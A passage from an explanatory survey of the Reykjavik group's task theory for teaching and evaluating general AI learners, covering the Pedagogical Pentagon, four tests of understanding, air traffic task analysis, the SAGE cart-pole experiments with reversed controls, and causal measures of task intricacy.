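The assumption that a system would have a long childhood in which it knows little has also held up poorly. Bieger and colleagues gave reading combined with internet access as an example of a step that would let a system acquire vast amounts of knowledge. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text from the start of their training, so their developers have no comparable period in which to teach them slowly.

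Bas Steunebrink, who worked with the Reykjavik group on task theory, took a similar approach in a project that the Future of Life Institute describes. Researchers would teach a machine, monitor it as it grew, and test it in complex, unforeseen environments that challenge its goals, rather than rely only on mathematical proof. The project puts more weight on testing than *Safe Baby AGI* did, so safety depends on how well the tests show what the machine has learned.

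### The Pedagogical Pentagon, 2017

Bieger was due to publicly defend his doctoral project proposal on 29 October 2015 (Sigurdardóttir, 2015, *Artificial Pedagogy*), and IIIM reported that he presented it at the doctoral consortium of the 2016 AGI conference. It is unclear whether he finished the thesis. Thorisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* lists doctoral theses he supervised by Helgi Páll Helgason (2013) and Arash Sheikhlar (2024) but none by Bieger, though the list is selective.

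*The Pedagogical Pentagon* (2017), by Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, presents the project's most general framework. It defines teaching as "the intentional act of helping another system learn" and divides its study into five parts: learners, task-environments, testing, training and teaching. Training gives the learner knowledge and testing provides information about the learner, both through the learner's interaction with a task-environment. Teaching connects the two, because the teacher uses test results to choose the next training.

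In the formal account, an intelligent agent is an imperfect optimiser of some objective function, a rule that assigns a number to how well things are going. The teacher and the learner are both such agents, with different but overlapping environments. The learner is part of the teacher's environment, but the teacher need not be visible in the learner's. The teacher's task is to change what the learner knows, can do or wants, within limits on time, money and permitted actions.

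A teacher can influence a learner by creating its whole environment, modifying an existing one, or changing the teacher's own behaviour within it. A driving instructor, for example, could build a simulator, put out cones in a car park, or start giving instructions earlier. The teacher normally does not change the learner's structure, including its kinds of memory and reasoning. That structure limits the choice of methods, since an analogy is useless to a learner that cannot reason by analogy. Bieger and colleagues gave the example of a chess teacher who does not know that a pupil is deaf. Their theory should predict that the teacher will first try explaining aloud and then change strategy, and also identify the better strategy to start with.

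Tests can also mislead a teacher. A pupil who does badly may lack the skill, misunderstand the instructions, or not care about doing well. A teacher who assumes a lack of skill may prescribe more practice when the pupil needs clearer instructions.

The framework organises questions but does not yet answer them. It gives no rule for choosing among the nine tutoring methods and makes no prediction that an experiment could refute. It also defines some terms differently from the group's earlier work. In 2016 the body counted as part of the task-environment, but here it is part of the learner's structure, so a blurred camera now belongs to a different corner of the pentagon. Tasks now have numerical objectives, whereas in the 2016 theory a task could only succeed, fail or remain in progress.

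### Four tests of understanding, 2016 to 2017

A teacher often wants a pupil to understand a task as well as perform it. Thórisson and three co-authors proposed a theory of understanding in 2016, and Bieger and Thórisson turned it into a set of tests in *Evaluating Understanding* (2017).

In this theory, a phenomenon is any group of variables and relations in the world that someone chooses to treat as a unit. Its inward relations connect its own parts, and its outward relations connect it to other things. A mechanic may know how a bus's engine works (inward) but not where the bus goes (outward), while a passenger may know only where it goes. An agent understands a phenomenon perfectly if its internal models capture all these relations accurately and completely, above all the causal ones. Understanding is therefore a matter of degree, and the group later used it to define a task's difficulty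 for a particular learner.

An evaluator usually cannot inspect the models directly, so Bieger and Thórisson developed the four tests that the group had named in 2016: prediction, achieving goals, explanation and re-creation. They considered a test of prediction alone the least thorough. Their example was an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, with delays between some of its parts.

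In a prediction test, the evaluator gives the system some facts, each consisting of a variable, a time and a value, and then asks a question with one of the three missing. "What will the output be at time 5?" leaves out the value, and "When will the output be 1?" leaves out the time. The evaluator can also ask the system to infer causes from effects, in which case several answers may be right. For example, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, so three combinations of inputs could produce an output of 1. A system with accurate models can fail such a question because it cannot reason backwards or can give only one answer, so failure does not prove a lack of understanding.

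Success does not prove understanding either. Suppose one switch turns on both a hall lamp and a stair lamp. A learner that watches the lamps for a month can predict the stair lamp from the hall lamp without error. If someone asks it to light the stairs, it may connect a battery to the hall lamp, because it has learned only that the two lamps go on together. A learner that knows about the switch would have made the same predictions. To tell the two learners apart, the evaluator has to test a case where the correlation breaks, for instance by asking whether the stair lamp will go out if somebody unscrews the hall bulb.

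Another way to do this is to set the system a goal. In the circuit, it might have to turn an output on before time 10 while keeping another point off. The system controls two of the inputs and can only observe the third, so it has to work backwards from the output and allow for the delays. To ensure that goals are achievable, Bieger and Thórisson suggested taking random actions from the starting state and using a resulting state as the goal. They proposed making the test harder by choosing states that rarely occur. However, Nkhumise and colleagues found with their robot arms that rarity under random behaviour is an unreliable guide to difficulty.

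To explain something, the system has to pick out the causes that matter rather than list everything it knows. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If one input was already 1 and the other has just changed to 1, a good explanation of the change in output names the second input.

Bieger and Thórisson wrote in 2017 that virtually no AI system could give such explanations. Large language models now produce explanations on request, but on a familiar subject they may be repeating their training data. Changing the phenomenon, as Bieger and Thórisson suggested, is a more useful test in such cases. Their example was to ask a system that can explain tennis how to play it in microgravity.

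Re-creation tests whether the system knows which features are essential. For example, it could be asked to build an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates, which reverse a signal. The solution is to reverse both inputs, feed them into the AND gate and reverse the result. A system that has only memorised the usual wiring diagram of an OR gate will not find this solution.

Bieger and Thórisson acknowledged that a system without understanding could pass some of these tests, but thought it unlikely to pass all four. They reported no trials with AI systems. They considered a general-purpose system's ability to acquire understanding more important than its understanding of any one thing, and proposed to measure that ability by testing the system before and after a period of learning.

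### Task analysis and cumulative learning, 2018

The group's most practical work on teaching concerned air traffic control. With support from Isavia, Iceland's aviation authority, Bieger and Thórisson developed a method for analysing a task to build a curriculum from it. *Task analysis for teaching cumulative learners* (2018) describes the method as drawing on expert knowledge of the task, the learner and teaching in general. *A Task Analysis for Automating Arrival Control* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) sets out the procedure in detail.

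Developers, clients and users first score a candidate task on criteria such as how well it divides into parts, how easily they can measure success and how much training data they have. They then list every decision the task requires and draw a graph of which decisions depend on which others. For each decision they record the inputs, the output, a method if they know one, and a test of success. Applied to doing the laundry, the result might look like this:

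| Decision | Input | Output | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a care label | Photo of the label | Highest safe temperature; dryer allowed or not | Agrees with the printed symbols |
| Sort the clothes | Label data, colours | Separate loads | No load mixes white and dark clothes |
| Choose a programme | Label data for one load, stains | Temperature and duration | No item gets hotter than its label allows |
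| Choose how to dry | Label data | Dryer or clothes line | Nothing unsuitable goes in the dryer |

The other three decisions all depend on reading labels, so a teacher would start with that. Bieger and Thórisson call this a decision-based decomposition. They also divide a task by features of the situation. The learner could begin with clean cotton, continue with stained cotton and clean wool, and finish with everything combined. The last stage is necessary because a stained woollen jumper poses a new problem. The stain may need hot water, which would shrink the wool.

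The remaining division is by function, or what the system does for its users at each stage. It might at first only warn about a red sock among the white shirts, later suggest a washing programme, and eventually start the machine. People can use the functions it has mastered while it learns others, and it can hand difficult cases back to them.

Bieger and Thórisson compared four air traffic tasks and chose arrival control, which keeps landing aircraft safely apart. In their simplified version, the system predicts each aircraft's landing time from its distance and speed, detects pairs that would land less than a minute apart, and tells one aircraft to fly 10% faster or slower. For example, two aircraft flying at 400 km/h from 60 and 62 km away would land 18 seconds apart. If the first speeds up to 440 km/h, the gap grows to about 67 seconds, which resolves the conflict unless the first aircraft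 would now land too close to one ahead of it.

The system earns 10 points for each landing and loses 1,000 for each conflict. It loses no points for delays, so it could avoid risk by slowing aircraft down far more than necessary. Bieger and Thórisson planned to include delays and fuel costs in the full version. A programmer could also hand-code a solution to the simplified task, since each of its three decisions has a known method. The simplified task was meant for trying out teaching methods before adding wind, rain and faulty observations.

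A system for real air traffic control would need to keep adding skills, because the rules can change from one day to the next. The group called this ability cumulative learning. Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, broke it down into learning several tasks, learning from experience as it arrives, learning for as long as the system operates, using old knowledge to acquire new knowledge, and learning from very few examples. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2019), in *Cumulative Learning*, stressed that the learner must also unify new information with what it already knows, without catastrophic side effects.

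*Requirements for General Intelligence* also rates eight approaches to AI on 19 requirements, based on their designs rather than test results. NARS and AERA, a system that Thórisson had helped to build, received partial marks for letting people trace the system's decisions and full marks on every other requirement. Neural networks failed most of the requirements. A full mark was supposed to mean that a system met a requirement immediately or with minimal changes. But in the technical report on arrival control, Bieger and Thórisson estimated that getting AERA to run for the project would take at least 24 person-months, because it was complex and poorly documented and its original developers had left.

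The low marks for neural networks are also partly out of date. Bieger and Thórisson wrote that learning from a single example was "out of the question" for these networks and that they could not handle inputs of varying size. Large language models accept texts of very different lengths and can often pick up a new task from one or two examples in a prompt. However, this learning does not change the network itself, so it is lost when the prompt is gone unless someone stores it or trains the model further.

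## Causal models of tasks, the SAGE platform and the reception, 2020 to 2026

By the end of 2018 the Reykjavik group had definitions, requirements and a prototype, but hardly any results comparing learners. From 2020 Thórisson, Leonard Eberding, Arash Sheikhlar and Matteo Belenchia built a new test platform, ran five learners on it, and rewrote task theory in terms of causes and effects. Bieger did not co-write the resulting papers.

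### A balancing task with reversed controls

The SAGE platform (Simulator for Autonomy and Generality Evaluation) appeared in 2020 as the successor to FraMoTEC. It lets an evaluator adjust individual properties of a task and give it to systems ranging from ordinary reinforcement learners to systems intended to have general intelligence.

Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, used SAGE to test what happens when a familiar task suddenly changes. The task was cart-pole, a standard problem in which a learner keeps a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, here with a force of 10 newtons every 0.02 seconds. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. The researchers counted the task as learned when 100 consecutive attempts averaged 195 steps,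 or 3.9 seconds.

In the first phase the controls worked normally. The researchers then reversed them, so that the command for "left" pushed the cart right, and finally changed them back. A person who noticed the reversal would only have to swap two buttons, because the cart and the pole behaved as before.

Four of the five learners used reinforcement learning: a Q-learner; a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which estimates the value of each action with neural networks; a policy-gradient learner, which directly adjusts its rule for choosing actions; and an actor-critic, which learns both a rule and values. The fifth, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), is based on NARS principles.

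All five did far worse as soon as the controls changed, and most never regained their original level while the controls stayed reversed. Most did badly again when the researchers restored the controls, because retraining had overwritten what they had first learned. Only ONA performed about as well in the last phase as in the first. A further test with the actor-critic supports the overwriting explanation. The first and last phases each lasted 250 attempts, and the reversed phase 250, 500, 750 or 1,000. The longer the reversed phase, the worse the actor-critic did afterwards.

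The Q-learner and the DDQN, however, met the success criterion sooner after each change than in the phase before. Eberding and colleagues attributed this to the learners' continuous exploration. Another possible reason, given their settings, is that both began by choosing every action at random and only gradually acted on what they had learned, and the researchers did not restart this process when the controls changed. A learner that acts at random cannot balance a pole, whatever it knows, so the first phase was bound to be slow.

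An extra signal showing whether the controls were reversed helped the DDQN, the actor-critic and ONA. The Q-learner and the policy-gradient learner never met the criterion with it, possibly because their settings did not suit the changed input.

The experiment is better evidence about how each learner coped with change than about which learner was best. ONA and the Q-learner cannot handle continuous quantities, so the researchers divided the range of each sensor into intervals for these two. This left ONA with 256 possible situations and the Q-learner with 2,592, while the other three learners received continuous readings. ONA could also choose not to push. The group defines a task as including its sensors and actuators, so the five learners did not face the same task.

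Eberding and colleagues concluded that a learner in a changing world must predict the effects of its actions, notice when a prediction fails, and recognise what a new situation has in common with an old one. They had not yet run AERA on the task, but they expected it to cope well. When its well-tested models suddenly fail, AERA treats this as a change of context, stores the models, and reloads them if the old conditions return. The experiment did not isolate any of the three abilities, because ONA differs from the other learners in many ways.

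### Tasks as causal diagrams

SAGE could change a task in a controlled way, but nobody could calculate how much harder the change made it. The group tried to develop a way to do this in Belenchia's master's thesis, *Towards a theory of causally grounded tasks* (2021), and in two papers for that year's AGI conference, *Elements of Task Theory* and *About the Intricacy of Tasks*. Both papers are in the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel, Iklé and Potapov (2022).

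The new version of the theory builds on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a causal diagram, arrows lead from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The diagram distinguishes observing an event from making it happen. In one of Pearl's examples, a court orders an execution, a captain passes the order to soldiers A and B, and either soldier's shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Someone who sees that A has not fired can conclude that the prisoner is alive, because B must not have received the order either, but someone who prevents A from firing cannot, because B may still fire. An intervention therefore removes the arrows that lead into the variable it sets.

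Belenchia gave this story to NARS, which correctly answered three questions about observations, such as whether B had fired if A had. But Belenchia could not ask the harder questions, because the language of NARS had no way to express an intervention. Large language models can now answer such questions in ordinary English.

Belenchia added three labels to Pearl's diagrams to describe tasks. The controller can set manipulatable variables and read observable ones, and goal variables must reach or stay within a certain range. A sensor reading is a separate variable from the thing it measures. Fog, for example, would have an arrow to the reading of a car's position but not to the position itself. The model represents time by repeating the diagram for each moment, and each action or observation can use energy.

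In the diagram for cart-pole, the push is the only manipulatable variable. The controller observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The goal variables are the position and the angle. Six equations connect these variables. The thesis gives the limit for the angle as 12 radians, which must be a slip for 12 degrees, because its equations keep the angle between −π and π. With a limit of 12 radians, the learner could never fail by dropping the pole.

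The diagrams suggest a principled way to divide a task into subgoals. To open a bicycle lock with a known three-digit code, a person has to turn three independent wheels, so the task has three subgoals. If one wheel set the first two digits together, there would be two. A designer can also merge two diagrams by joining the variables they share. For the delivery robot whose two stages drew on one fuel supply, the merged diagram would contain a single fuel variable that affects both stages. This would show why the 2016 rule of multiplying the shares fails, but it would not give the right answer.

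*Elements of Task Theory* adds that the level of detail is part of a task. Correcting a spelling mistake with a word processor is a different task from correcting it by setting individual transistors. The controller's sensors and actuators determine the finest level that matters. A designer may also choose a coarser level, with actions such as "open the door" for a controller that already knows how to open doors. Belenchia anticipated the objection that this makes the task depend on the learner, and replied that the designer can always restate the task in basic commands to the actuators.

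### Measuring intricacy

The group calls its measure of how complicated a task is in itself, whoever performs it, intricacy. Belenchia proposed four ways to measure it, in order of preference:

1. the smallest number of causal models needed to capture the relations that lead to a goal, where a causal model is a rule that a system can use forwards to predict and backwards to plan;
2. the number and length of the causal chains involved, and the complexity of the functions in them;
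3. the size of the smallest tree of actions that completes the task;
4. the size of the solution space relative to the number of possible action sequences, taken from the 2016 theory.

The thesis also says that any such measure of intricacy should be unaffected by variables that make no difference to the solution. Belenchia illustrated this with a light that depends on three switches, then added 997 switches that do nothing. The extra switches may confuse a beginner, but they don't change the mechanism that turns on the light.

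Belenchia did not apply the four measures to this example, but a simple version is easy to calculate. Suppose the light comes on once someone has pressed each of the three working switches, in any order. If there are no other switches, three random presses can occur in 27 sequences, and six of them turn on the light. With 1,000 switches, six of a billion sequences do.

| Measure | 3 switches | 1,000 switches |
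|---|---|---|
| Causal models, one for each working switch | 3 | 3 |
| Causal chains that lead to the light | 3 | 3 |
| Shortest solution | 3 presses | 3 presses |
| Chance that three random presses succeed | 22% | 6 in a billion |

The chance of success is therefore the only measure that breaks the rule. It also exaggerates how hard the problem is for a beginner, who could press every switch once and be certain of success after 1,000 presses. The example also contradicts the thesis's claim that intricacy is inversely proportional to the relative size of the solution space.

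*About the Intricacy of Tasks* keeps the first two measures and drops the others. In their place it counts hidden confounders, meaning variables that the controller cannot observe but that influence the path to the goal. This takes some account of perception, which the 2016 share of solutions ignored. The paper gives values for four tasks in which an agent has to reach a certain position:

| Task | Causal models | Causal mechanisms | Hidden confounders |
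|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 2 | 2, linear | 0 |
| Grid with visible walls | 4 | 4, linear and non-linear | 0 |
| Grid with invisible walls | 4 | 4, linear and non-linear | 2 |
| Continuous space, by turning and driving | 5 | 5, linear and non-linear | 0 |

The group ranked the last task as the most intricate, a ranking that assumes one additional model matters more than two hidden variables. The paper lists the measures in order of weight but does not give the weights or test the ranking on any learner.

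Neither the thesis nor the paper gives a value for cart-pole. Counting one model for each of the six equations gives six, more than for any of the navigation tasks. But substituting the two equations for acceleration into the equations for speed and rate of turn leaves four longer equations that describe the same motion. The "smallest number" of models thus depends on how much a single model may contain. The second measure partly addresses this by taking into account the complexity of the functions, which Belenchia suggested measuring with standard methods from statistical learning theory. Without a rule for combining the two measures, however, evaluators could still assign different values to the same task.

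Counting models also leaves out how fast things happen. Shortening the pole from 50 cm to 5 cm changes neither the arrows nor the form of the equations. By those equations, a pole leaning one degree, with no push, reaches 12 degrees in about 0.8 seconds if it is 50 cm long, but in only 0.25 seconds if it is 5 cm long. With the shorter pole, the controller has time for about 13 pushes instead of 40. Belenchia treated time pressure as part of difficulty rather than intricacy, but difficulty is defined for a particular controller, and the shorter pole leaves less time for every controller.

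### Difficulty for a particular learner

Belenchia defined difficulty as the combination of a task's intricacy and the controller's understanding. The parts of a task that a controller already knows how to do no longer count for that controller. The intricacy of the remaining parts is the "effective intricacy", which shrinks as the controller learns. For an electrician who can read the wiring, for example, the 997 idle switches add almost nothing to the effective intricacy.

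After the reversal in the cart-pole task, a learner with accurate causal models of the cart and the pole would have to correct only the link between its commands and the pushes, so the effective intricacy would be low. The reinforcement learners did not relearn the task as such a learner would. Effective intricacy could explain this difference, but an evaluator cannot easily tell which causal models a neural network contains, if any, and so cannot calculate the effective intricacy for that network. The concept suits systems such as AERA, which store explicit models, much better than the neural networks that most researchers wanted to test.

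In the thesis, a controller for which a task's difficulty has fallen to zero can perform the task repeatedly without error. Understanding alone cannot guarantee this, since an engineer may know exactly how a tightrope walker keeps balance and still fall off the rope. Belenchia separately listed factors that can make a task hard to learn or perform without adding to its intricacy, including delayed observations, misleading correlations, and a need for precise actions.

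*About the Intricacy of Tasks* brings some of these factors into a formula:

D = (C × I × R × N_T)

Here C is the controller, I the intricacy, R the available resources, and N_T the noise in the sensors and actuators. The × signs cannot stand for ordinary multiplication, because a task without noise would then have zero difficulty. The formula lists what difficulty depends on, but an evaluator cannot use it to calculate a value.

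The theory therefore still needed evidence that intricacy predicts how learners perform. Belenchia proposed building a task whose intricacy increases in steps and finding the step at which NARS, AERA and an actor-critic fail. Belenchia also proposed training each system on one task and testing it on a second with some of the same causal relations. The thesis reports no results from either experiment.

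### Objections from other researchers

While the thesis was in progress, other researchers raised three objections, which Belenchia recorded and answered. The most fundamental was about causation. Pei Wang and Patrick Hammer had argued in 2015 that an agent never knows enough about the world to establish true causal relations, and would do better to learn which events tend to follow which. Belenchia replied that the theory assumes objective causes only in the designer's description of the task. The learner has models that are more or less useful, and experience may prove any of them wrong.

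This reply works for cart-pole in a simulator, where the designer wrote the equations. In a real task such as air traffic control, designers also have only models of what causes what, and an intricacy value is no more reliable than their models. Belenchia left it to designers to make sure their description matches the world.

Another objection was that variables hold values whereas events bring about change, so a diagram of variables cannot represent actions. Belenchia answered that setting a manipulatable variable is an event, and that its effects take time and energy to unfold. A climber who aims for the summit, for example, does not arrive there instantly. Belenchia conceded that the relation between variables and events needed more work.

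Critics also asked how a task differs from a "problem" in ordinary computer science. Belenchia cited the group's 2016 distinction between the two and added that a task also sets conditions such as when the agent may start and how long it may take.

### Rival accounts and later evaluation

At the 2021 AGI conference, Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University presented a different formal account of tasks in *Symbol Emergence and the Solutions to Any Task*. In Bennett's definition, a task consists of situations and the correct responses to them, all described by binary variables. A solution is a statement from which an agent can work out every correct response. Some solutions list the correct responses, while the "intensional" solution uses the weakest and most general rules that suffice, as the rules of chess replace a list of all legal games. Bennett argued that an agent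 that always found intensional solutions would qualify as artificial general intelligence, because rules that assume as little as possible are the most likely to hold in new cases.

The two accounts treat the 1,000 switches in much the same way. Bennett's general rule would be that the three working switches are on. A list of every complete state that satisfies this rule would have about 10^300 entries, because the idle switches can be in any position. Bennett also offers a principle for choosing what to learn from a few examples, a problem that the Reykjavik group left to a future theory of learning. But Bennett's definition covers only a single decision and does not explicitly include the time, energy and physical mechanisms that the Reykjavik group considered essential.

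The work also received some attention from outside the group. At the same conference, Tyler Cody's *Mesarovician Abstract Learning Systems* presented a general mathematical description of learning systems. Cody cited the group's 2016 paper on task theory but built on an older general theory of systems.

The group moved on to related subjects. The student theses that Thórisson lists from 2022 to 2024 concern explanation, meaning, engineering design and causal generalisation. A paper on planning and explanation by Eberding, J. Thompson and Thórisson won the AGI Society's best paper award in 2024. Causal models remained central to this work, but more as part of how a machine thinks than as a way to describe its tasks.

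Other researchers measured difficulty from test results instead. Item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams, estimates how hard each question is from who answers it correctly. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo applied it to Atari video games in 2016 and found that success at some of the games did not indicate progress in AI. *About the Intricacy of Tasks* proposes calculating the intricacy of the same games and comparing the values with those from item response theory. This would have been a useful test of the paper's theory. Item response theory needs results from many systems, whereas an evaluator could calculate intricacy before any system had attempted the task.

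Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes testing general intelligence with games made for people. Ying, Truong and colleagues share the Reykjavik group's complaint that conventional benchmarks typically cover only narrow capabilities, and they also want a supply of tests that can keep growing. However, they measure machines against the range of human intelligence, a comparison that task theory was meant to make unnecessary by deriving the scale from the tasks themselves.
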